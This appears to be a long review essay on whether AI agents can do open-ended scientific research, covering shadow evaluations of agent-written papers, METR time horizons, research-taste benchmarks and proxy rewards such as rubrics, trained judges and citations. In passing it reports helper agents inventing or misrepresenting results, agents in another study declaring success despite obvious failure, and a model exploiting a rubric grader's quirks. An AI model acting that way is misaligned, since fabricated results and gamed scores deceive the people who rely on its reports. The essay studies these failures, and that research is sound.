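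Second, the agents mostly responded to criticism by adding caveats and making smaller claims, rather than designing a stronger test or looking at the problem differently. The TabPFN agent went through ten rounds of review and revision, each ending in a "weak reject". Its own reviewer pointed out that the failure of six hand-designed statistics doesn't establish that no better one exists. Nguyen later made nearly the same point. Africa observed that the Personas agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

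A researcher with no new idea can still abandon a failing project and return to an earlier stage, but the agents failed to do this too. The TabPFN agent rejected all six of its approaches within the first fourteen hours. It had more than 100 hours left, but instead of starting again, it changed the goal and spent the time on a paper about why the original goal was unattainable. The test's design may have encouraged this, since the agent had to hand in a paper and couldn't just report that it had failed, but it had plenty of time to try something else first.

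The agents also made poor use of their budgets. Both finished with more than half of their model credit unspent, although they could check the balance at any time. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. An agent can revise a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon, but Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models are poor at estimating how much an agent can do in an hour because they learn how long work takes from human writing.

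Finally, the agents lost track of their instructions. NeurIPS allows nine pages of main text, and both papers ran onto a tenth, so the conference would have rejected them without review. One agent never used its free credit for the best outside reviewing tool. On a project lasting days, the log becomes too long for the model to process at once, so the software replaces older parts with summaries, which can leave out instructions.

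These failures don't all support the idea that models are weak where no verifier can grade them. A program can easily check a page limit, yet both agents exceeded it. Forgotten instructions and unspent budgets look more like general problems with long projects, and developers could train against them with ordinary automatic checks. The first three failures fit the idea better, because no program can decide when a hypothesis deserves a second chance. The team disagrees about what caused those three, with some members blaming a lack of creativity and others blaming faulty reasoning or an inability to abandon an early conclusion.

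In the logs, the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. This is hopeful, because models may be better at recognising weak research than at producing strong research, and developers could then perhaps use the models' verdicts as training rewards. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record.

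The agents did not try to pass off bad results as good ones, a common worry about models trained to maximise a score. The Personas agent compared its method with a rival one under equal conditions and reported that the result overturned its main claim. Helper agents invented or misrepresented results five times, but the main agents caught every case before the final draft. Nguyen criticised nearly everything else about the TabPFN paper but called its honesty "commendable".

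### A second model on the same question

The OpenClaw scaffold might have limited the model's performance. A bug forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and five in the Personas run, and the agent lost some of its accumulated context each time. Two-thirds of the collaborators had said beforehand that a limited scaffold might explain a failure.

The team therefore repeated the TabPFN question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the company's software for running agents. The new agent had the same time and model budget. Whenever it stopped early, the software had another copy of the model review the paper and then prompted the agent to continue.

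This agent spent too much instead of too little, using up the $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. Most of the money went on trying out different hypotheses, so it had little left for a large test of the one it chose, and only a few hundred dollars for writing. The paper made no original contribution, had badly formatted figures and lacked appendices. The agent did clearly better than the first in one respect, by finding and using a dataset in which the change between old and new data had occurred naturally. The earlier runs had relied almost entirely on artificial changes.

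The repeat makes it less likely that OpenClaw caused the failures, though it covered only one question and the team spent less time adapting Codex to the task. An earlier experiment by the same group also suggests that OpenClaw was not the cause. An agent running an older Claude model in OpenClaw built an iPhone app and released it without human help, so the scaffold was evidently good enough for a long engineering project.

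### How much can two papers show?

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their study is small, with five runs on two questions. Two of the runs were early trials whose papers they thought were too poor to send to the reviewers. Both questions came from empirical machine learning at the level of a top conference, and agents might do better on more routine research.

The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had already answered the question in a particular way. Their preferences show in places. Africa, for example, wrote that the Personas paper "basically misses the point of our paper", in a side comment he would have left out of a real review. But the most serious objections, that a handful of failed attempts can't prove something is impossible and that a circular measure is a bad measure, don't depend on any preference for the original approach.

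Several members of the core team are known for arguing that AI is unlikely to improve itself explosively soon. They say this view could have affected how they designed the study and read the logs. To limit the risk, they worked with people who hold other views, collected predictions in advance and released the reviews and most of the logs. They withheld the logs and paper from the TabPFN run because the original study was not yet public.

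The study also had no human researchers attempt the same questions in six days. The original projects took months and used far more computing power, and a good doctoral student with the agents' deadline might also have written a paper that deserved rejection. The study therefore shows that these agents couldn't replace a months-long project with six days of machine work, but not that they are worse than people working under the same conditions. More time might not have helped much, since the agents left so much of their budget unused and the reviewers complained mainly about the choice of experiments, not the number.

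### AI papers in peer review

Some papers written by AI systems have passed review by people who didn't know an AI had written them. In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three papers by its AI Scientist-v2 system to a workshop at ICLR, a machine learning conference. One scored above the threshold for acceptance, and the developers withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand. The same year, the company Intology reported that ACL, a leading conference on language processing, had accepted a paper by its system Zochi. People had helped to prepare that manuscript and answer the reviewers.

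In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (January 2026), Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra of the AI lab Lossfunk reported four attempts to have a chain of six agents produce a machine learning paper. Three failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth led to a paper that Agents4Science 2025 accepted, but this was an experimental conference that required an AI as first author. Trehan and Chopra saw some of the same problems as Kirgis and colleagues, including fading memory on long tasks and weak taste in designing experiments. Their agents also tended to declare success despite obvious failure, whereas Opus 4.8 hedged its findings so heavily that the reviewers could hardly tell what they were. Models may have become more honest since then, but the two projects' set-ups were too different for the comparison to show this.

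An acceptance is weak evidence partly because peer review is inconsistent. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Reviewers also have only a few hours for each paper, and NeurIPS doesn't expect them to check every line.

The other reason is that generating papers is cheap. Suppose each of a system's papers has a 10% chance of acceptance. If its developer submits 20 of them, the chance that at least one gets in is

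```
1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88
```

This is the pass@k formula again, but here a success is weaker evidence of quality. A proof that Lean accepts is valid even if 999 other attempts failed, whereas a paper that a noisy reviewer accepts may be no better than the nineteen that were rejected. Interpreting an acceptance therefore requires knowing how many papers the developer submitted. Sakana's result is informative because it includes that number, one acceptance from three submissions, though workshops usually have lower standards than the main conference.

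### Newer models and METR's time horizon

Fable 5 was already stronger than Opus 4.8 when the shadow evaluations took place, but the team couldn't test it properly because Anthropic had deliberately restricted what it could do in advanced AI research. The team planned to repeat the study with more papers and newer models, including Fable 5 and Opus 5.

Other tests provide some evidence about stronger models. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before its release. On 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, Mythos 5 generally did better than an early version of its predecessor, and it solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve. But on a more open-ended research task, the same model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

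*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research organisation. None of the six met Epoch AI's standard for its employees, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra rank highest on its index of general capabilities. So a high benchmark score still doesn't guarantee satisfactory work, though the tasks did not test scientific discovery.

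METR is best known for a chart that tracks how fast AI agents are improving. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works. METR pays skilled people to complete a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time people needed. In simplified form, the curve is

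```
P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)
```

where t is the time a person needs, b sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the agent's "50% time horizon". When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. If b is 1 and the horizon is two hours, the agent has a 50% chance on a two-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one.

An agent's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can complete, though people often take it to mean how long the agent can work on its own. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent has an even chance of solving every two-hour task. A GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes always solved about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

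METR drew the tasks behind the chart mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and chose ones that a program could score against clear criteria. By May 2026 the tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It had also found that agents did much worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a program scored it.

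METR published its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The length of task that leading models can complete had been doubling about every four months, or eightfold a year, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

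The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. METR's original analysis treats the time people need for each task as exactly known, even where few people tried the task or none succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for this uncertainty in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. However, accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

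The update also included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new ways of evaluating AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The results on designing evaluations are hard to interpret. Newsroom America reports that METR's employees considered none of the designs useful, but also that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Both could be true if a design can clear METR's bar without being one its researchers would use, but the article doesn't define the bar. Models seem to have improved at this work, though apparently not yet enough to save METR much effort. METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on tasks like these will remain hard to establish.

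That same week, OpenAI similarly reported that its models do worse on real tasks assigned by its employees than on the easier and more verifiable tasks in METR's original collection. The two sets of tasks differ in both difficulty and checkability, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

### Beyond machine learning

Almost all of this evidence comes from AI research, where an experiment is a program that an agent can write and run within hours. The smaller amount of evidence from natural science also comes mostly from work done on a computer.

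*Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (December 2025) introduced the Scientific Discovery Evaluation, a benchmark covering biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. Experts described research projects that interested them, divided these into smaller scenarios and wrote questions about each. Models answered the questions and then worked on whole projects, where they had to propose hypotheses, design simulations or experiments and interpret the results.

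The leading models did worse on these questions than on general science benchmarks, and models from different companies shared many of the same weaknesses. Larger models and longer reasoning brought diminishing gains. But the models sometimes did well on a whole project after scoring poorly on the questions about its parts, so grading the parts separately can underestimate a model's ability as well as overestimate it. Guided trial and error can apparently make up for gaps in knowledge, at least when the project gives the model useful feedback. The results are a year old, and much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested.

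OpenAI's LifeSciBench (2026) contains 750 research tasks in the life sciences, many with data attached. Practising scientists wrote the tasks and a rubric for each, and a model uses the rubrics to grade the answers. The tasks are more realistic than exam questions, but each comes with its question and standard of success already written.

The closest counterpart to the shadow evaluations is *Real science is harder than benchmarks*, which Ahmed and colleagues posted in June 2026. They had specialised AI systems write full research papers, and experts compared each paper with a published study. The topics included machine learning for drug development and computer simulations of interacting agents. Because the original studies were public, the systems might have seen the answers. Kirgis and colleagues avoided this problem by using unpublished work. The graders had not written the original studies,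 so they had less reason to favour them, but they also knew the questions less well.

None of these tests shows how an agent would handle a study like the one on migrating birds, where the habits in the logs would probably do more damage. When the TabPFN agent dropped an idea after one small test, it lost a few hours and could have returned to the idea the same day. A biologist who drops an idea after a badly designed experiment may have to wait for the next migration to try again. But the slower pace would also give people time to review the agent's plan before fieldwork begins.

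## Can models judge which research is worth doing?

A shadow evaluation tests an agent on a whole project, so it is hard to tell whether a poor outcome came from a poor idea, a poor experiment or a misread result. Several newer tests are designed to isolate research judgment, and their results seem at first to contradict each other. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reports that the best model designs experiments more efficiently than human experts. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) reports that nearly all leading models do no better than chance at picking the stronger of two research proposals.

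Both results can be true, because skill at one of the three parts of research taste (choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results) doesn't guarantee skill at the others. A biologist could design excellent experiments on bird migration that answer an unimportant question. Another could choose an important question but then mistake random variation in the data for evidence that birds sense magnetic fields.

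### Designing experiments on a budget

TasteVal consists of eight tasks from AI research, such as selecting training data or adapting an existing model to a new purpose. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that developers can't train on them, but they published one unused task. In it, the researcher gets about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages and has to select 500 million that will train a small model to predict good text in all nine. A program then measures how well the model does.

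The model under test describes an experiment, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, implements it on a single GPU and reports the result. The model then chooses what to try next, and the cycle repeats until it has used 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours have passed. Because every run uses the same coding agent, a model can't score well just by being a better programmer.

For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to read the relevant literature for 4 to 16 hours. The experts then worked with the same coding agent and the same budget, but without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. The baseline for each task was the best human attempt, which is a harder standard than a typical expert's attempt.

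The benchmark defines taste as efficiency in the use of computing power:

```
compute multiplier = GPU hours the expert needed / GPU hours the model needed
```

The multiplier compares how long an expert and a model take to reach the same score. If the expert needed all 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models. Its multiplier of 2.3 means it matched the expert's final score after about 17 hours. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model could be anywhere from slightly more efficient than the experts to more than four times as efficient. The interval is wide because there are few tasks and the multipliers often differ between them by orders of magnitude. The 2.3 is also partly indirect, since the method compares the newest models with Claude Opus 5 and then converts the result into a comparison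 with experts. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, and a run with an expert cost $9,123.

The rate of progress depends heavily on the measure. The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, a sixteenfold increase per year, compared with every 14 months before then. Jaffe and Sherburn also compared final scores, regardless of how long the models or experts took to reach them. By that measure, the models' results relative to the experts' have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, or grown about 1.8-fold a year, with no clear acceleration.

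The two trends can differ because scores usually improve more slowly as a project goes on. Suppose an expert's score is 0.9 after 20 hours and 1.0 after 40, while a model's is 1.0 after 20 hours and 1.1 after 40. The model has a compute multiplier of 2, but its final result is only 10% better. So the recent acceleration is mostly in how soon models reach a good result, and much less in how good their final results are. Anyone who uses TasteVal to forecast the pace of AI research should probably say which matters more for the forecast.

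### Is improving a fixed score really taste?

TasteVal gives the model a problem, a dataset and a number to improve, and the model can usually check that number within ten minutes. The obvious objection is that somebody else has already done the hardest part. Jaffe and Sherburn largely accept this. They call what they measure "experimental" taste, and write that they leave out significant aspects of taste, "such as picking problems worth solving". They also deliberately made the tasks easy to verify.

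They tested part of the objection by hiding the score on four of the tasks. The models still knew that a program would grade their work, but not how, so they had to build their own measures of progress. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had also seen the score when they set the baseline, so the comparison is unfair to the models. If the estimates are roughly right, the models lost about half their efficiency without the score. But these tasks still had a target, even though it was hidden, and basic science may not have one.

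To check originality, Jaffe and Sherburn also had another model sort 540 of the models' final submissions by how much they departed from published work. Most of the weaker submissions used a known recipe with adjusted settings, while most of the stronger ones combined known methods in a new way. None of the 540 contained a component missing from the literature, nor did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs.

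The experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% adjusted a known recipe, 72% combined known methods and 8% changed the structure of a known method. A task with a 40-hour budget and a score to improve evidently doesn't call for much invention, so TasteVal can't show whether models are capable of it.

### Interpreting results

The experts were better at interpreting results in these runs. Training the same model twice gives slightly different scores because training involves random choices. The strongest human researchers measured this variation in their first experiment and then ignored any single improvement smaller than it. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to see whether a gain was real. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, while the experts usually changed one thing at a time.

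Developers could probably train away this weakness, like the overlong papers in the shadow evaluations, because a program can repeat an experiment and check whether the gain recurs.

Models are getting better at a related skill, predicting a result before running the experiment. A researcher who can predict a result reliably doesn't have to use GPU time to get it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments from the earlier results in the same project. The crudest forecast is that the next score will equal the last one. Some of that forecast's error is unavoidable because of randomness, and the best models have eliminated about half of the rest.

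Much interpretation also consists of judging arguments that no further experiment will settle. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) describe LMCA, a benchmark for this that they built at the nonprofit Redwood Research with Anthropic. It contains 560 short texts that take a position in philosophy, decision theory or AI safety, and 1,461 arguments against them. Experts rate the arguments on qualities such as strength and correctness, and a model then rates the same arguments.

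According to Epoch AI, the score is the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. A score of 100 means the model's ratings rise and fall exactly in step with the experts', and a score of about 0 means the two are unrelated. Experts don't fully agree with each other, so Cooper and colleagues estimate that even an ideal model would score only about 85.

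Todd extrapolates from steady improvement on LMCA over the last three years that models will match experts in the first half of 2028. Cooper and colleagues loosely expect scores to start levelling off near the ceiling around August 2027. But Todd allows that conceptual reasoning and research taste may be improving more slowly than average.

The LMCA trend is probably the best evidence in the group that models can improve where no verifier applies, since philosophers have argued about some of these questions for decades. But one researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the arguments, so a high score partly reflects agreement with her. She and her colleagues checked this on about 50 arguments, which four to six people rated independently and then discussed for seven or eight hours. The index also covers only how well a model assesses arguments somebody has already written. It doesn't yet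 measure the separate skill of seeing which argument to make about a puzzling result.

### Choosing between proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton's TASTE more closely resembles choosing a research project. A model is given two proposals for AI safety research and must predict which one experienced researchers would prefer. An earlier attempt, *TastyBench*, used how quickly papers gained citations as its standard, but its developers suspected this was a flawed proxy for quality.

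Opus 4.6 took 93 proposals that people had written for Anthropic's research fellowship, inferred questions that might have motivated them, and wrote 135 new proposals in answer to such questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience then scored the new proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them rated each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

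At first, when one researcher preferred one of two proposals written for the same question, a second researcher agreed only 53% of the time. A benchmark built from those preferences would have been useless, because even a good human judge would have scored close to chance. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only judgments in which a researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion, which raised agreement to 68%. They also required the two proposals' scores to differ by at least two points and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, with an estimated human agreement of 77%.

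The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. With 92 pairs, guessing would usually score between about 40% and 60%, so even this result is only just distinguishable from chance. More thinking seemed to help, since Fable 5 scored 48% at its lowest reasoning-effort setting. Opus 5 was near chance, although it had the highest score on Cooper and colleagues' wider index of conceptual reasoning. One possible reason is that a careful reader can often find the flaw in a bad argument from the text, whereas the value of a proposal depends on how the world will turn out.

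Part of the models' weakness seems to be a bias toward proposals that answer the stated question more directly. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score of 60% implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right, which is worse than guessing. In those 18 pairs, both proposals answered the same question, and models tended to prefer the more direct one, despite instructions not to focus on this. When the team removed the question, the models improved by 17 percentage points on these pairs. Eighteen pairs is a very small sample, but the bias is plausible for systems that developers train heavily to follow instructions.

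Filtering for agreement makes the benchmark measurable, but it also removes many of the choices for which taste matters most. Baig and colleagues used transcripts of the discussions to work out why researchers had disagreed. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, and leaving those cases out does not weaken the benchmark. But 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about things like how well a technique would work, and 21% from different views of importance, tractability and novelty. A researcher with unusually good taste would stand out by being right about these real scientific disagreements.

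Agreement doesn't guarantee that the experts are right, either. In 1550, most astronomers would confidently have preferred a research proposal that assumed the Earth stood still. Nobody carried out the 50 proposals in the benchmark to see which produced useful results.

### Comparing proposals with what people published

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) judged research proposals against the work of a whole research community instead of using a panel. They collected the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and had agents write proposals from it. They then compared more than 90,000 proposals with the papers researchers in those areas published between January and August 2026.

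Their headline figure is that agents reach about 26% of the human level, and it is easy to misread. It concerns the papers that each document cites. For any two documents, the measure is

```
J = number of papers both cite / number of papers either cites
```

If two documents cite 20 papers each and have 5 in common, J is 5/35, or about 0.14. Zhong and colleagues find the 2026 paper with the highest J for each proposal, and the proposal with the highest J for each 2026 paper. They average each set of J values and combine the two averages into one score. Then they compare the 2026 papers with one another in the same way. In machine learning systems, human papers scored 20.8% against each other, while the best set of proposals scored 4.9%, or 24% of the human level. The 26% is the average of such ratios. It doesn't mean that a quarter of the proposals were good or matched a real paper.

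The figure for the ideas themselves was 18%. A language model judge compared the proposals and papers part by part. The table gives some of the results for machine learning systems, as the share of 2026 papers for which the judge found a match.

| Compared with | Problem | Motivation | Approach | Research plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other 2026 papers | 28.3% | 42.6% | 4.0% | 7.2% |
| Proposals by Llama 4 Scout, given topics | 10.0% | 20.3% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
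| Proposals by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, given topics | 1.8% | 3.0% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the agents struggle less with finding a direction than with turning it into a concrete approach. That holds mainly for agents that had been assigned a topic. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose freely in the field of automated research, its proposals covered only 36 kinds of task, compared with 200 in the same number of human papers, which suggests that it had trouble choosing problems. Assigning topics raised the number to 125.

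Resemblance to published work may be a poor standard for originality, though. A dull proposal that followed the fashion could match more of the work published in the next eight months than a truly original one, which might match none. The benchmark's results also give some reason for doubt. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched the most human ideas but received the worst ratings from human reviewers, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few and received the best.

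The comparison is also uneven. Researchers usually work for months and drop their weaker ideas before publishing a paper, while an agent had 20 steps to write a proposal. Measuring how much this matters would require giving human researchers the same literature and collecting their first ideas.

Zhong and colleagues addressed the first worry by having eleven reviewers assess 192 documents without being told where they came from. If the unmatched proposals were overlooked opportunities, reviewers should have rated them highly. On a scale from 0 to 100 for expected success, they gave unmatched proposals 47, matched proposals 54 and human papers 71. So the unmatched proposals look weaker on average, not just different. However, the reviewers correctly identified 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, which may have affected their scores, and again nobody tested whether the proposals would succeed.

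IdeaTaste also used mostly small or cheap models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so its results are little evidence of what Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra would propose.

### Ranking one's own ideas

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested those two models and four other recent ones. Each model received seven new papers on language processing and proposed five small follow-up experiments for each paper. Before any experiment ran, the model forecast the results and ranked its five ideas. A separate agent then ran all the experiments, including the lowest-ranked ones, so there were, unusually, outcomes to compare with the models' judgments.

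Three language models rated 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of these also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. About 5% of all the experiments opened a new direction. On one paper, the four larger models all wrote down the same experiment first, whether they worked alone or in teams.

The models' rankings of their proposed experiments added little. A model's first choice was the judges' favourite in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick, but taking the experiment it had written first worked about as well. The models' forecasts of how the experiments would turn out were more accurate than a simple base rate, but no more accurate than those of a fresh copy of the same model that had read only the paper and the five plans. Reading the code and searching the literature apparently had not helped the model that proposed the experiments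 predict their results.

Kanke's results also show that a model can be strong in one part of taste and weak in another. Opus 5.5 was the most efficient designer of experiments in TasteVal, but only 10 of its 65 proposals were both non-obvious and beyond what the paper had done. For GPT-6 Astra, 42 of 70 were. Models assigned all of these labels, and there were no human researchers for comparison, so the results are better evidence of differences between models than of a gap between models and people.

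Of the three abilities, models have clearly shown only experiment design, and only on short computational tasks with a score to improve. Their interpretation is uneven, because they are getting better at assessing arguments but tend to take small gains at face value. They have not yet shown that they can choose problems worth solving. The tests so far can't rule it out, because none of them let models and people choose problems freely, investigated those problems, and then tracked whose answers mattered.

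## Can a reward be built for work that no checker can grade?

Rewarding good choices could improve how a model chooses problems, but this requires a way to score them. Where no verifier exists, developers have tried using another model's judgment, similarity to a known good answer, citations from other scientists and the results of experiments. Each of these is a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for a goal nobody can measure directly. GRPO can use any of them as readily as Lean's 1 or 0. But after millions of training attempts aimed at raising the score, a higher score may no longer mean better work.

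### Rubrics, and how they wear out

A rubric is a list of written criteria for grading an answer. For the bird question, one criterion might be that a proposed experiment can distinguish a magnetic sense from navigation by the stars. Gunjal and colleagues turned such lists into a training method called Rubrics as Rewards. A strong model writes a separate rubric for each training question, guided by a reference answer, and a second model grades every attempt against that rubric. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the method consistently worked better on medical and scientific questions than asking a model for one overall grade.

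Problems arise when a model trains for long against the same rubric. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model this way to write short stories. Its reward climbed almost to the maximum as it learned the grader's quirks, but a stronger model's comparisons of its stories with the untrained version's showed no continued improvement.

Their method makes two changes. First, the judge, a frozen copy of the model from before training, compares stories in pairs, and a story's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. A judge that would give every story 8 out of 10 can often still pick the better of two, so GRPO has differences in reward to learn from. Second, the method adds a new criterion every 100 training steps, so the reward has changed by the time the model has started to exploit one criterion. The newest criterion gets half the weight and the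 older ones share the rest equally. When the fourth is added, for example, it counts for 1/2 and each of the other three for 1/6.

With this method, the model kept improving for more than 1,000 steps, whereas earlier methods levelled off within a few hundred. Human readers preferred its stories to those of the untrained model 70.5% of the time. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations, it improved on the untrained model by 14.6%, a larger gain than from training with a separate rubric for each question.

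A model can improve by grading its own work because recognising a good story is easier than writing one. When Motwani and colleagues had a model write several stories and pick its favourite, the favourite was better on average than a single attempt, and the advantage grew with the number of stories. But this only works where the model can already tell good work from bad. In the shadow evaluations, the agents' own reviewer spotted many of the flaws that the experts later found. In the TASTE benchmark, however, most models did no better than chance at picking the stronger of two research proposals, so their judgments would be of little use for training a model to choose problems.

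Rubrics work best where people can say in advance what the product must do. In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write small web applications. Code with faulty format or syntax scores 0, and code that would fail when run scores 0.1. Other code scores between 0.2 and 1, depending on how many of the listed requirements it meets and how serious its failures are. The grading model also identifies the lines that probably caused each failure, and when an attempt is below average, the training algorithm penalises those lines up to three times as heavily as the rest. This partly solves a problem with basic GRPO, which penalises everything in a failed attempt equally. The share of applications that passed one benchmark rose by 14.4 percentage points to 41.25%.

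The requirements for a web page might include a button that opens a panel. Nobody could have written a similar list for explaining what was wrong with Mercury's orbit. Requiring a new theory of gravity would have given away the answer, and requiring an unseen planet would have rewarded proposing Vulcan, which does not exist.

### Training the judge

A judge can also decide for itself what to look for. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, describe a method called RLLM, in which a language model reasons about several answers before comparing them. Training has two stages:

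1. The judge practises on problems with known answers. Its own verdicts are then checkable, so it can learn from verifiable rewards.
2. The judge compares answers from a second model, and its preferences become that model's reward.

It helps to train the judge on answers from the model it will later grade. A judge trained this way gave better rewards than a larger model that had only received instructions. The method improved performance on mathematics and physics problems, and on instruction-following tasks that had no reference answer.

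A judge of this kind can even be more accurate than a program. Many formulas can be written in several ways, and a rule-based checker may treat two equal forms as different. Aggarwal and colleagues collected 168 cases in which such a checker and OpenAI's model o3 gave different verdicts on whether an answer matched the correct one, and o3 was right in 158 of them. Many of the simpler verifiers used in training have this weakness, though Lean does not.

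The weak point is the step from the first stage to the second. A judge that is accurate on problems with known answers can recognise a correct derivation, but it may not be able to recognise a promising hypothesis. Open questions have no answer key to test whether it can.

### Comparing with a reference answer

A cheaper method uses no judge at all during training. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, start from a good answer to each question. A language model reads it once, lists the key points and extracts a few keywords for each. It also writes short programs that check features of style such as length and formatting. During training, ordinary code looks for the keywords in each new answer and scores every key point as

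```
longest run of keywords in the same order as the reference
----------------------------------------------------------
number of keywords in the longer of the two lists
```

The matching terms don't have to be consecutive in the reference. If the reference mentions "magnetic field", "eye" and "blue light" in that order, an answer that mentions only "magnetic field" and "blue light" scores 2/3. The final reward is the average of the content and style scores.

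A small model trained this way averaged 31.1 on five tests of open-ended instruction following, compared with 28.8 when trained with a leading reward model and 28.3 when trained with a rubric and a model judge. The scoring added less than 1% overhead to training.

But an answer stating that birds do *not* sense the magnetic field with their eyes under blue light contains the same keywords in the same order, and would get full marks for content. More fundamentally, the method rewards resemblance to an existing answer. Einstein's explanation of Mercury's orbit would have scored low against a reference answer written in 1900, because none of its central ideas appeared in the physics of the time.

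### Learning taste from citations

Citations reflect how the scientific community as a whole judges research, and databases already record huge numbers of them. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used them to train one model to judge research and another to propose it.

They began with 2.1 million papers posted online up to 2024. They paired papers from the same narrow field and about the same date, because older papers have had longer to collect citations and some fields cite more than others. In each pair, they marked the paper with more citations as preferred. They kept a pair only if the difference was at least 8 citations and at least 30% of the higher count. For example, they would exclude a pair with 100 and 75 citations, because the difference is only 25% of the higher count. This produced 720,341 pairs, 83% of them from physics.

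The judge model, Scientific Judge, receives the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, reasons about them and picks one. Its reward is 1 if that paper has more citations and 0 otherwise. Citation counts are known, so this is ordinary training with a verifier. The open-ended part is treating the more-cited paper as the better one.

| Judge | Papers up to 2024 | Papers from 2025 | Conference review scores |
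|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B before training | 69.7% | 71.7% | 76.8% |
| The same model after training | 82.7% | 83.1% | 88.5% |

A judge's answer counted as correct only if it picked the right paper in both orders of presentation. Guessing at random each time would therefore score 25%, and always picking the first paper would score 0. This makes some of the smallest models' gains look more impressive than they are. One rose from 5.3% to 61.9%, presumably in part because it learned to answer consistently.

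A version of the judge trained only on computer science also improved at judging mathematics and physics. The gains persisted when Tong and colleagues compared papers linked to the same academic, so the judge probably hadn't just learned to spot famous laboratories. But the test papers were fairly easy to tell apart, since the more cited paper in each pair had at least twice as many citations. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model without this training, scored 81.6% on the older papers, only about a point lower than the judge.

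The second model, Scientific Thinker, reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and proposes several follow-up ideas. The judge compares every pair of ideas (28 comparisons for eight ideas), and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons it wins. After training on 4,000 papers, the larger version's ideas beat those of the same model before training 81.5% of the time.

Citations account for only part of that gain. When an untrained judge supplied the rewards, the ideas still won 73.0% of the time. An even contest would give 50%, so about 23 of the 31.5 points came from training against a model's existing preferences, and citation training added the other 8.5. Citation training added 12.5 points on ideas prompted by later papers.

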